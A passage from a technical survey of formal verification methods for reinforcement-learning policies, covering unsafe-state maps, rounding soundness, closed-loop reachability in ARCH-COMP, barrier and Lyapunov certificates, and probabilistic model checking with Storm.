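Retraining is the least demanding use of a map of unsafe states. If 0.3% of the marked inputs are safe, the developer wastes a few training runs. Missing a quarter of the unsafe region is also tolerable, since the next map may include it. The developer needs a new map after each round of retraining because the new weights may have new faults. A tool that takes a minute is therefore much more useful than one that takes two hours.

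A shield, by contrast, needs an outer region that provably contains all the unsafe inputs, which the developer can get from INVPROP or from PREMAP's upper bounds. A map that covers only 90% of the unsafe inputs would let the other 10% through. A shield built on an outer region will sometimes block actions that were safe. The developer could instead map the *safe* inputs and block everything else, but then the shield would let through any unsafe input that the map wrongly includes.

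To estimate risk, a team needs to know how often the policy visits each part of the input set. A region that fills 2% of the set could account for half of all decisions, or none. According to *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, PREMAP2 accepts non-uniform input distributions, so a team could weight the regions by how often each state occurs in recorded runs. Those recordings probably contain few of the rare states that cause accidents, so the weights for those states could be inaccurate.

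A map of unsafe states is more useful to a developer than a single counterexample, but the survey's ratings don't reflect this. The survey rates exact enumeration Yes and PREMAP only Partial, even though PREMAP mapped all three RL policies in the comparison and exact enumeration could not map any of them. A team that relied on the ratings alone would wrongly try exact enumeration first.

### How far to trust "proved"

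Even an ordinary "unsat" may not be a proof. Kaulen and colleagues report that the verifier NNV has a mode for larger networks and inputs that uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, and gives only probabilistic guarantees. Users should therefore check which mode produced a result before calling it a proof.

Rounding can also make a genuine proof fail to hold for the deployed network. Near 100,000,000, the standard 32-bit number format can store only multiples of 8. Suppose a network adds 100,000,000 to its input x and then subtracts it again. In exact arithmetic the output is x, but the computer outputs 0 for x = 3 because 100,000,003 rounds to 100,000,000. A verifier could correctly prove that, in exact arithmetic, the output is at least 1 whenever x is at least 1, and the deployed network would still violate that property at x = 3.

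Trained policies rarely contain such large constants, and their rounding errors are usually tiny, but the errors matter when two actions have almost the same score. The 2δ margin for approximate networks also covers this case if δ is the largest rounding error in a score.

The verifier also rounds in its own calculations, so a bound that should be 0.50000001 might come out as 0.5. A tool can guard against this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers state that it maintains floating-point soundness, but many tools come with no such guarantee.

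The result can also depend on the hardware. Rounding makes the order of additions matter, and different processors may add a layer's terms in different orders. In VNN-COMP 2025, some counterexamples held on one machine and failed on another. Some tools also gave outputs for their counterexamples that differed from those of the reference software, ONNX Runtime, so the organisers used only ONNX Runtime's outputs. For a deployed policy, the equivalent test is to run the counterexample on the robot's own computer.

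The organisers usually don't know the right answer to a task in advance. When tools disagree, they accept "violated" only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. A tool's "incorrect" results can therefore include true violations with a missing or invalid counterexample, as well as false proofs, so the total is a poor measure of how often its proofs are wrong. A false proof also earns full points if no other tool finds a counterexample.

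SoundnessBench tests verifiers for such errors. It uses networks trained to have counterexamples in known places that the usual search methods are meant to miss. Any tool that reports a proof on a task with a planted counterexample is wrong, even if no other tool can find the counterexample. A tool that passes may still have bugs that these networks don't trigger.

A verifier can support an individual result with a proof that a much simpler program checks step by step. To prove that the absolute-value network's output y stays below 1.5, the verifier lists the four ReLU cases and gives a contradiction for each. For example, when only the first ReLU is active, y equals x, which is at most 1, so y can't be 1.5 or more. Whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an impossible statement such as 0 ≤ −0.5, so the verifier only has to record the weights.

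The checker confirms that the list of cases is complete and does the arithmetic in exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the weights, so a bug in the verifier's search can't make the checker accept a false proof. However, the verifier has to record its steps as it runs, and a proof with a million cases is a very large file. A checked proof is still about real numbers, so the checker would accept the proof about the network that adds and subtracts 100,000,000.

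## Verifying whole runs: adding a model of the environment

A proof about single decisions needs only the policy network, but it doesn't establish that whole runs are safe. Even if the agent starts in a safe state and the policy takes an acceptable action in every state, a run can still become unsafe, because the proof doesn't cover how the environment responds to those actions.

### The missing premise

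That argument also holds only if an acceptable action in a safe state leads to another safe state. Suppose a car is catching up with a lorry that drives at constant speed, and a verifier has proved that the policy brakes fully whenever the gap is below 20 metres. If the car is closing at 30 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by 30²/(2 × 5) = 90 metres before the car matches the lorry's speed. The policy can therefore satisfy the requirement at every step and still hit the lorry. At that closing speed, a state with a 20-metre gap is unsafe even though the car hasn't hit anything yet, because no action can prevent the collision.

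Control theorists call a set of states *forward invariant* if the policy never takes the system out of it. If every state in such a set is acceptable and the run starts inside the set, the run is safe however long it lasts. In the lorry example, the set of all states with a positive gap is not forward invariant. To check whether a set is forward invariant, the user must specify how each action changes the state, which a query about single decisions doesn't require.

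### ACAS Xu in closed loop

Most work on the ACAS Xu networks concerns single decisions, such as the head-on property. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) instead examined whether the aircraft collide. The networks compress a lookup table that the designers computed from a Markov decision process. They were not trained by reinforcement learning, but they map situations to actions just as a trained policy does.

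The environment model makes assumptions that favor the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory immediately, turning at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. A collision means that the two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, and the analysis checks for this once a second.

Bak and Tran round the state to a grid before the network reads it. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, so the analysis can run it on each one, whatever its architecture. The search works backwards from the collision states. Each step computes which states could have come one second earlier and keeps those in which the network gives the advisory assumed for that step. If the search reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where encounters begin, it has found a complete path to a collision.

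With a coarse grid, the search had to check 1,267,200 groups of collision states. It usually found a path to a collision in less than a minute, and the aircraft still collided when Bak and Tran replayed such paths on the original networks without rounding.

In one case, the network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. The advisory is reasonable, but it was already too late to avoid the intruder when the network could first act. Another case, a tail chase, is more worrying because the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turns it back into that path. The head-on property does not cover this encounter, so proving that property would not have helped.

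Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, and proved in 32 minutes that the rounded system never collides. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and the original networks also had a collision. The successful proof is about the rounded system, so it applies to a real aircraft only if its software also rounds its inputs, and only as far as the generous assumptions hold.

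Random simulation found some of these faults but missed the extreme ones. In level flight, each batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 collisions. When the aircraft were also converging vertically, the average fell to 0.07 per batch, or roughly one collision in 14 batches. The fastest aircraft in those collisions flew at 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

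### Chaining copies of the policy

A policy does not need rounding if the solver can analyze the network and the environment together. The most direct way is bounded model checking. It chains k copies of the policy with the transition rule, as described earlier, and the solver searches for a run that starts in a permitted state and reaches a bad one within k steps.

The tool whiRL verifies runs of reinforcement-learning policies, using Marabou as its solver. Its case studies come from computer systems and include a policy that sets the sending rate of an internet connection. That policy reads a sliding window of recent measurements, so most of the next observation is the current one shifted by one place. The newest measurement can take any value in a plausible range. The user must supply that range and the shifting rule, but no equations of motion.

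If the solver finds an unsafe run, the policy has a real fault, provided the transition rule is accurate. If it finds none, the policy is safe for k steps but could still fail later. The computation required grows quickly as k increases.

whiRL 2.0 adds k-induction, which can settle runs of any length. The solver first checks that no run goes wrong in its first k steps. It then checks that any k safe states in a row, starting from anywhere, lead to another safe state. If both hold, no run can ever go wrong.

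The check can start from any state, including states the policy would never reach, which is why using several states in a row matters. A car 5 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second has not crashed yet, but it will within a second. With k = 1, this state makes the proof fail. With a larger k, the solver must also find safe states that lead up to it, and it may find none because the policy would have braked earlier. Some properties need a very large k, or an additional condition that excludes the unreachable states. whiRL 2.0 partly automates the search for such conditions.

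### How reachable sets grow

Reachability tools compute sets of states instead of searching for a single bad run. They start from the set of possible initial states, bound the policy's actions over that set, and use the environment model to enclose all possible next states. They repeat this for each following step. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, no run reaches one.

Each enclosure is slightly too large, and the next step has to start from it. Suppose the state is a single number x, and the policy computes the action u = −0.5x, which two ReLUs can do exactly. Each step adds u to x, so x halves. If x starts between −1 and 1, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that stores only these two intervals has to allow for x = 1 together with u = 0.5, although the policy outputs −0.5 at x = 1, so it puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. The computed range grows by half at every step.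 After ten steps it is about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001.

Linear bounds in terms of x avoid this because they preserve the relationship between state and action. With well-chosen lines for the two ReLUs, the next state lies between 0.25x − 0.25 and 0.25x + 0.25, so it stays within ±0.5, and this bound is exact.

The tools differ mainly in how much of this connection they keep. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can represent curved sets. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach describe the motion of the physical system with Taylor models, each a polynomial plus an error interval. immrax uses intervals or polytopes. When the enclosures are still too loose, a tool can divide the initial set and analyse each piece separately, which requires many more runs.

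### What the tools could verify in 2026

The four tools took part in ARCH-COMP 2026, where the 12 benchmarks use networks with at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. Sasaki and colleagues describe only the docking and navigation policies as trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the results for these and for two other benchmarks that were difficult for several tools. A time means the tool verified the requirement.

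| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, standard policy | 412 s | 135 s | No result | Not verified |
| Navigation, robust policy | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | No result | No result | Smaller initial set only, 7.5 s |
| CartPole | Smaller initial set only, 227 s | Not verified | No result | No result |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | No result | Smaller initial set only, 9.5 s |

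In the navigation task, a robot must avoid an obstacle for six seconds and then be in a goal region. The two policies have the same architecture, but the standard one was trained on individual states and the robust one on sets of states, to make its actions less sensitive to small differences in the state. CORA verified the robust policy about 180 times faster than the standard one. CROWN-Reach had to split the set of initial states into 640 pieces for the standard policy but only 25 for the robust one.

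The standard policy is closer to what most teams have, and only two of the four tools could verify it. Verification is much easier for a team that can retrain, but the team ends up with a new policy.

No tool verified docking on its full initial set. For 40 seconds, the spacecraft's speed must stay below 0.2 plus a small multiple of its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit, because the spacecraft's motion and the policy are fairly simple. But CORA's developers report that their reachable set "explodes over time", which a simpler limit would not prevent.

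The initial set also leaves very little room for overestimation. In its worst corner, the spacecraft starts at a speed of 0.396, where the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure that is 2% too large crosses the limit before the policy takes its first action. JuliaReach succeeded after halving the range of initial velocities, which lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198.

CartPole is hard for a different reason. The policy acts every 0.02 seconds and the requirement runs to ten seconds, so the proof has to cover 500 decisions, each of which can add to the error. CORA verified it after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its width in each of the four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the volume. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach used 1% of the width in six dimensions, or one trillionth of the volume. These proofs are correct, but they cover far fewer starting states than the benchmark requires.

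### Propagating bounds through the policy and the environment together

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, which treats a whole run as one large graph. CLIPPER encloses the nonlinear parts of the equations of motion between linear bounds and places them in the graph alongside the layers of the policy network. Bound propagation can then run through the policy and the environment together over many steps, while preserving how the current state depends on the initial one.

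When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split the state into pieces at any step of the run, whereas the usual approach for single decisions splits only the initial state. On two benchmarks, allowing later splits made the final reachable set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller for the same number of pieces.

CLIPPER can also split ReLUs into active and inactive cases, but it never did so on the ARCH-COMP benchmarks. In its first pass over a benchmark with a 500-neuron controller, only seven neurons could switch state. Most of the looseness came from the equations of motion. A faster network verifier would therefore help little with policies of this size.

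In discrete time, CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 instances and CORA, the next best, solved eight. These totals include instances whose requirement does not hold, which a tool could solve just by computing the reachable sets. Of the eight instances whose requirement Akinwande and colleagues treat as true, CLIPPER certified six and CORA five. CORA was faster on both navigation policies, taking 265 seconds on the standard one while CLIPPER took 865. Neither tool verified docking or the quadrotor.

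### When a change to the environment changes the verdict

CORA had verified the quadrotor in ARCH-COMP, where time is continuous. Its failure in the discrete-time comparison could simply come from loose bounds. In other cases, changing the environment model makes a true requirement false.

In the VerticalCAS benchmark, a pilot responds to advisories to climb or descend, and can choose among several accelerations for most of them. The requirement covers every choice, but some tools cannot handle all the combinations, so the organisers also allow a fixed rule. If the aircraft's initial vertical speed is −22.5 and the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, CORA proves that the aircraft stay apart. With the same networks and starting positions, CORA finds a violation, meaning a near collision, if the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. A user who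 read only the first result would wrongly think the system safe for every permitted choice.

The verification result can also depend on how often the policy updates its action. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its torque constant between readings. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verify that the pendulum's angle is between 0 and 1 radian from half a second onwards. immrax supports only continuous feedback, in which the torque changes at every instant, and with it finds a run that is still outside this range after half a second.

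Both verdicts can be correct, because they concern different systems. A digital controller runs at a fixed rate, so the version with a held torque is closer to a deployed policy. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, had already traced disagreements on the pendulum and on a second benchmark, Attitude Control, to immrax's assumption. The disagreement on Attitude Control is less clear in 2026, because the table of immrax's results marks the benchmark as violated but the accompanying text describes it as verified.

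Replacing continuous time with discrete steps has a similar effect. The usual method, forward Euler integration, multiplies the current rate of change by the step length and adds the result to the state. Akinwande and colleagues used this method, following the ARCH-COMP organisers. They found that the pendulum requirement and two requirements on a benchmark called TORA then fail, although CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach had verified all three in continuous time.

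The instances appear to be the same, since the appendix of *Closing the Loop* gives the same initial sets, goals and time steps as ARCH-COMP. The appendix describes the output scaling of one TORA controller differently, and the evidence that the TORA requirements fail comes from sampled runs. Neither point matters, because no controller could meet the TORA requirements after the discretisation.

TORA is a cart on a spring, with a rotating arm inside that the controller moves. The cart's position x₁ changes at the rate x₂, its velocity, and x₂ changes at the rate −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃, where x₃ is the arm's angle. Without the arm, the cart would swing back and forth at a constant amplitude √(x₁² + x₂²). An Euler step of half a second multiplies this amplitude by √1.25, or about 1.12, and the arm can reduce it by at most 0.05 per step. The amplitude starts at 0.86 or more, so it is above 0.97 from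 the second step onwards. The goal region contains no state with an amplitude above 0.93, and after the first step the cart is still far to one side of the goal, so it never reaches the goal, whatever the network does.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on one of the certified instances. In another TORA task, the cart's position has to stay within ±2 for 20 seconds, and the appendix gives a step of one second. If the cart starts at position 0.65 with velocity −0.65, its position after three such steps is −2.3 or lower under any controller, which violates the requirement. Yet Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER and four other tools certified this instance. The experiments most likely used a finer step than the appendix states; if they did not, one of CLIPPER's six certifications is false.

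A team that discretises its own environment can catch this kind of error with little effort by simulating a few runs with the discrete model and again with a much smaller step. If the runs diverge within the time limit, a verdict on the discrete model is little evidence of how the robot will behave.

### Certificates for runs of any length

Reachable sets cover only a limited time, five seconds in the ARCH-COMP cruise-control task. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that a cruise control's safety must not depend on how long the trip is. A certificate removes the time limit by proving the missing premise itself.

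Let h(x) be a function that is at most 0 when a state x is acceptable, and let x′ be the state that follows x under the policy. The certificate is another function, V, which marks the states with V(x) ≤ 0 as safe. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- if V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0, so every marked state is acceptable
- if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(x′) ≤ 0, so the policy never leaves the marked states

Control theorists call such functions barrier functions, although definitions vary. Both conditions concern a single step, but together they cover runs of any length.

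This method works on the earlier example, in which x halves at every step. Suppose a state is acceptable if |x| is at most 1.2, and take V(x) = |x| − 1. Every marked state has |x| ≤ 1, so it is acceptable. The next state has V(x′) = 0.5|x| − 1, which is at most −0.5, so it is marked too. These two checks prove safety at every future step, whereas the interval method's bounds had grown to ±58 after ten steps.

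Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, turn these conditions into ordinary verification queries. Their nine control tasks are the origin of the cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP. For the second condition, they build one network out of several. The state x goes into the policy, the state and the action go into a model of the dynamics, and the resulting x′ goes into a copy of V. Another copy of V reads x directly. The combined network has two outputs, V(x) and V(x′), and the verifier searches for an input where the first is at most 0 and the second is at least 0. (If both are exactly 0, the "counterexample" is a false alarm, because the condition allows it.)

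Although this query describes a closed loop, a tool for single decisions can take it without modification. The user still has to supply a model of the dynamics, and this method requires the dynamics, the policy and h to be piecewise linear. If a ReLU network approximates nonlinear equations of motion, the user has to account for the approximation error separately.

Yang, Hu and colleagues take a given policy and train only V. They first fit V to the worst value that h will reach on the rest of the run. They then use a gradient search to look for states that violate the conditions, and train V further on these states to correct it. When the search stops finding violations, a mixed-integer solver either proves the conditions or finds another counterexample. Because the policy stays fixed, this method is much easier to use with an existing policy than the Lyapunov method described earlier, which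 trains the controller and its certificate together.

Training on counterexamples tends to shrink the region that V marks as safe, sometimes to nothing. A V that is positive everywhere marks no state as safe but still passes both checks, so a "proved" result is useful only once the user has confirmed that the region contains the states where runs will start. The user should also confirm that x′ stays inside the box of states that the queries cover, because the proof does not cover V outside it. Checking even a fairly small V in four dimensions can take more than two hours.

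If no useful V exists for the trained policy, a filter can use a certificate for a more cautious policy instead. Before each action, the filter predicts the next state. If the certificate marks that state as safe, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the cautious policy's action. The combined system stays in the region marked safe if it starts there and the model is correct, whatever the trained policy does. But the filter becomes part of the deployed policy and can lower its return.

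### What a Lyapunov proof adds

A barrier function shows that the system avoids bad states, but not that it reaches its goal. A Lyapunov function, the energy-like certificate described earlier, can show that it does. The verifier must check that V(x′) < V(x), instead of V(x′) ≤ 0, throughout the region from which the system is supposed to recover. That region is normally the set of states where V is below some limit c. Since V falls at each step, a run that starts there cannot leave, provided the region lies entirely inside the box of states the verifier checked.

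The LSNC-ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025 shows what a verifier needs to verify whole runs. Kaulen and colleagues describe a neural controller for a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, and a Lyapunov function trained with it. The true equations of motion contain sines and cosines. The designers replaced these equations with a small ReLU network that approximates the motion, so that tools that don't support trigonometric functions could take part. The proof therefore applies to the approximated motion rather than to the true equations.

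Each query covers a ring of states where V lies between two values, c₁ and c₂. A proof for one ring shows only that the requirement holds there, so a stability proof needs rings that cover the whole region. The centre is the hardest part to verify because V is zero at the goal and cannot fall further. The required decrease therefore becomes tiny close to the goal, and even slightly loose bounds can stop the verifier from proving it.

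### Reusing a proof about the environment

Training a certificate is unnecessary if someone has already proved which actions are safe. Teuber and colleagues start from a *control envelope*, a rule that permits a range of actions in each state, and a proof that any controller obeying the rule is safe forever. Their method, VerSAILLE, derives a query from the envelope to check whether the network always chooses a permitted action. If it does, the safety proof also applies to the network. That proof can model the physics directly with differential equations.

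The car and the lorry illustrate such a rule. Let p be the gap and v the closing speed. With full braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car can avoid the lorry as long as v² ≤ 10p. Suppose the policy acts once a second. If it does not brake, the gap shrinks to p − v by the next decision, so it may hold its speed only if v² ≤ 10(p − v). Otherwise it must brake fully, which preserves v² ≤ 10p. At a closing speed of 30 metres per second, the car must therefore brake at any gap below 120 metres, rather than 20. Unlike the original requirement, this rule makes the whole run safe, and a verifier can check it one decision at a time.

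The crosswind example from the specification language Vehicle works the same way: a separate proof reduces "never leave the road" to a condition on one output of the network. In both cases, someone has to understand the environment well enough to write such a proof. Much of this work already exists in the control literature for aircraft collision avoidance and cruise control, but a team building a warehouse robot with an unusual gripper would probably have to start from scratch.

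The resulting query can also be too complicated for most network verifiers, because they accept only linear conditions and the braking rule contains v². Teuber and colleagues built a second method, Mosaic, that replaces the nonlinear conditions with linear approximations, passes the pieces to an existing verifier, and uses exact reasoning where the approximation leaves a possible counterexample. With it they proved safety for unlimited time in some VerticalCAS scenarios and mapped the unsafe regions in others. The theory behind VerSAILLE covers sigmoid and many other activation functions, but the tool accepts only ReLU networks.

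## Replacing the policy or environment with a simpler model

Checking a single decision can't show how likely a taxi is to strand a passenger before it finishes its second job, and the closed-loop tools in ARCH-COMP give verdicts without probabilities. Methods that answer such questions usually start by replacing the environment with a finite list of states, the policy with a decision tree, or the physics or camera with a neural network.

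The RL-readiness criterion marks methods down for replacing the policy or environment with a simpler model. For example, Marzari and colleagues rate PL-MDP, which bounds the probability that a policy meets a requirement on whole runs, only Partial, and their table lists its input policies as "abstracted". Whether a proof about the replacement also holds for the original depends on how the user built the replacement.

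### Running the policy on a finite model

Gross and Spieker's method requires the user's Markov decision process to have finitely many states and actions. A program runs the policy in the initial state and adds every state that the policy's possible actions can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more.

Each transition probability combines the policy's probabilities with the environment's. In Gross and Spieker's example, the policy in state A chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7. "Up" leads to state C with probability 0.8 and "down" with probability 0.4, so the chance of moving from A to C is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. The resulting model is a Markov chain, which has no choices left. The model checker Storm can compute the probability of an event in it numerically.

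The program runs the network without translating it into constraints, so the network's size and activation functions don't matter. For example, the policy for the game Crazy Climber has two layers of 1,024 neurons. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same method with a language model as the policy. But the policy must act on the current state alone.

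Gross and Spieker compared their method with a shortcut that always takes the policy's most probable action:

| Task | Probability in question | Most probable action only | Policy that samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Crossing the road safely | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |
| Avoidance | Collision within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |
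| Crazy Climber | Collision at any time | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |

On Crazy Climber, the simplification makes a policy that collides with probability 1.0 look perfectly safe. That probability is less informative than it seems, because the property has no time limit and even a tiny risk that keeps recurring makes a collision certain eventually. A limit of 100 steps, as in Avoidance, would show whether a collision is likely soon.

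In all three tasks, the sampling policy reached every state in the model. Storm built the whole Crazy Climber model without the policy in 0.4 seconds, so nearly all of the 22 minutes must have gone to running the network and building the chain from its outputs. A deterministic policy is much faster to check because it reaches fewer states.

This method loses no information about the policy's behavior within the model. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) points out that no observer could distinguish two policies with the same Markov chain. The result carries over to the real system if the model has the right states and transition probabilities. Gross and Spieker's version of Freeway keeps the chicken in the middle column and has fewer pixels than the original game. They trained the policy on this version, so the 0.7 is correct for that policy, but we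 could infer little from it about a policy trained on the original game.

A user who knows the probabilities only roughly can give a range for each one. Storm supports such interval models, as Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*. The result holds if each range contains the true probability.

### What a finite model makes possible

Storm can also compute the highest probability that any policy could achieve. For Freeway this is 1.0, so a better policy could improve on the trained policy's 0.7. In the game Frozen Lake, an agent on slippery ice moves in the intended direction only a third of the time, and no policy reaches the goal with a probability above 0.822. If a developer needs 0.9 there, further training cannot achieve it.

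The Frozen Lake figure comes from *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), which also checks a requirement on a taxi. The taxi must complete two jobs, and until then it must never have less than 4 units of fuel while carrying a passenger. Storm computes the probability that a policy meets this requirement over runs of any length. The models have up to 16,496 states.

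Gross had a language model read each environment model and write the policy's weights directly as numbers, without any training, and then checked the result with Storm. In all 18 runs of the main experiment, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the first accepted network achieved the best possible probability. The networks were small, with at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons, but 40 of the 95 answers across all experiments still had weights of the wrong shape, usually because a matrix that should have had 32 rows was off by one or two.

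This automates policy design, but a person still supplies the environment model. The language model designs the policy from the same environment model that Storm checks, so an error in that model can go unnoticed. For example, if the environment model wrongly let the taxi refuel anywhere, the policy could rely on that and still pass. A policy trained in a separate simulator might expose the error.

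Volk and colleagues show how to build models for Storm in Python. A team with a small Python simulator could therefore use a script to generate the model's states and transitions, although any mistakes in the simulator would carry over to the model.

A correct model can also be too narrow. Gross took six networks that complete two taxi jobs with probability 1 and checked whether they also complete three. Four did so with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The two-job model ends when the second job is finished, so it doesn't cover what the taxi does next.

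### A spurious counterexample and its removal

Listing every state is impractical for most continuous systems. In *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Bacci (2021) tried it with states rounded to three decimal places, and going beyond six time steps took more than five hours. The alternative is to group states together and reason about the groups.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with positions 0 to 8, and position 8 is the top of a staircase. At position x, the policy gives "right" a score of |x − 4| and "left" a score of 1.5, so it moves right at positions 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7, and left at 3, 4 and 5. The robot starts at 0, walks to 3, steps back to 2, and alternates between the two forever. The policy would send it towards the stairs from 6 or 7, but it never reaches those positions.

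A first abstraction might have two groups, positions 0–7 and position 8. One group leads to another if any position in the first leads to a position in the second. Position 7 leads to 8, so the abstraction contains a path from the starting group to the stairs. The real robot can't follow this path, because it moves from 0 to 1. A path like this, which exists in the abstraction but not in the original, is called a *spurious counterexample*.

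Refinement splits the group that caused the problem. Separating position 7 gives the groups 0–6, 7 and 8, but the path remains because 6 leads to 7. Separating 6 as well leaves a first group of 0–5, whose members lead only to one another. The stairs are now unreachable, which proves the policy safe for runs of any length. Splitting between 3 and 4 at the start would have proved this in one round, so the choice of split affects how many rounds are needed. If the robot could also start at 6, the path 6, 7, 8 would be real and no refinement would remove it.

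The same loop can be applied to the network. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) merges neurons to make a smaller network, so that a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. If a verifier finds a counterexample, the method checks it on the original network and splits some of the merged neurons if it is spurious. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) explains that the spurious counterexample guides this refinement. The loop always ends, at the latest when the original network has been restored, whereas a continuous state space can be split indefinitely.

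### Predicate abstraction on planning problems

The predicate abstraction mentioned earlier comes from *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022). It handles policies that choose from a list of actions in problems with bounded whole-number variables. It groups states using conditions such as x ≥ 4. The policy is safe if every real transition has a counterpart between groups and no path between groups reaches an unsafe state.

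A solver checks whether one group leads to another by looking for a state in the first group where the policy picks an action that leads into the second. The query includes the whole network, and a general SMT solver was far too slow. Vinzent and colleagues instead let the integer variables take fractional values so that they could use Marabou. If Marabou returns a fractional state such as x = 2.4, the method splits the query into x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3 and tries again.

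The policies had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and each run had 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. On a version of Blocksworld where the policy must restack blocks without putting too many on the table, the method proved every start state safe once the conditions captured everything except the costs of moves. On a sliding-tile puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 groups of start states safe. Listing all reachable states ran out of memory on both problems.

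On Racetrack, by contrast, listing the states verified each policy in under a second, while predicate abstraction proved nothing until the conditions separated every state, so that no states were grouped together. Grouping states is worthwhile only if the property depends on a few features of a large state space.

Verification methods differ in how they handle a policy that picks an unavailable action. Vinzent and colleagues treat the run as over, so a policy that gets stuck counts as safe. COOL-MC, the program that connects Gross's policies to Storm, instead substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. A proof under either rule applies only if the deployed code follows the same rule.

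### Upper bounds for policies that sample

A policy that samples its actions may brake with probability 0.6 in one state and 0.9 in another, even if both states are in the same group. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore labels each transition between groups with a range of probabilities. The checker assumes the worst value in every range and the worst states in every group. This gives an upper bound on the real policy's failure probability, provided the equations of motion are right.

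Wide ranges make this bound too loose to be useful. Suppose the unsafe action's probability lies between 0.01 and 0.2 within a group, and the run passes through the group twice. The upper bound on the probability of taking that action at least once is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the action's probability is 0.01 in the states the run visits, the true probability is about 0.02. Splitting the group until the part the run visits has a range of 0.01 to 0.03 lowers the bound to about 0.06.

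Bacci and Parker's program keeps splitting until no action's probability varies by more than a chosen spread within a group. It computes the ranges with mixed-integer programming, so the network must use ReLUs. The program can also save time by merging a new group into an earlier one that contains it, which makes the bound looser. The policies came from PPO and had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. These are some of the results:

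| Task | Steps | Shape of groups | Merging | Spread | Bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangles | Yes | 0.1 | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangles | No | 0.1 | 0.006 | 91 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Octagons | Yes | 0.1 | 0.0 | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangles | Yes | 0.5 | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | No | 0.33 | 0.031 | 152 min |
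| Inverted pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | Yes | 0.5 | 0.057 | 71 min |

The first three rows cover the same policy and starting states. The analysis using octagons proves that the policy can't fail within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 is entirely due to coarse groups. A high bound is therefore hardly evidence of danger, although a low one is good evidence of safety.

The horizons are short. They were typically the longest for which the analysis finished within three hours, and the pendulum's horizon covers only six decisions. Model checking can handle long runs when the state space is finite and fairly small. This method provides probabilities for continuous systems, but only over short runs.

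*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an earlier paper by the same authors, covers deterministic policies whose actions sometimes fail, for example because of a faulty motor. Its method splits the states into regions until the network picks the same action throughout each one or the regions reach a minimum size. The abstraction is simpler because it needs no ranges for the policy's choice of action.

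### Verifying a decision tree instead of the network

VIPER (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trains a decision tree to imitate a network policy. Each branch compares one input with a threshold, so a solver can handle the tree far more easily than the network. *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) objects that an extracted tree is not guaranteed to be equivalent to the network.

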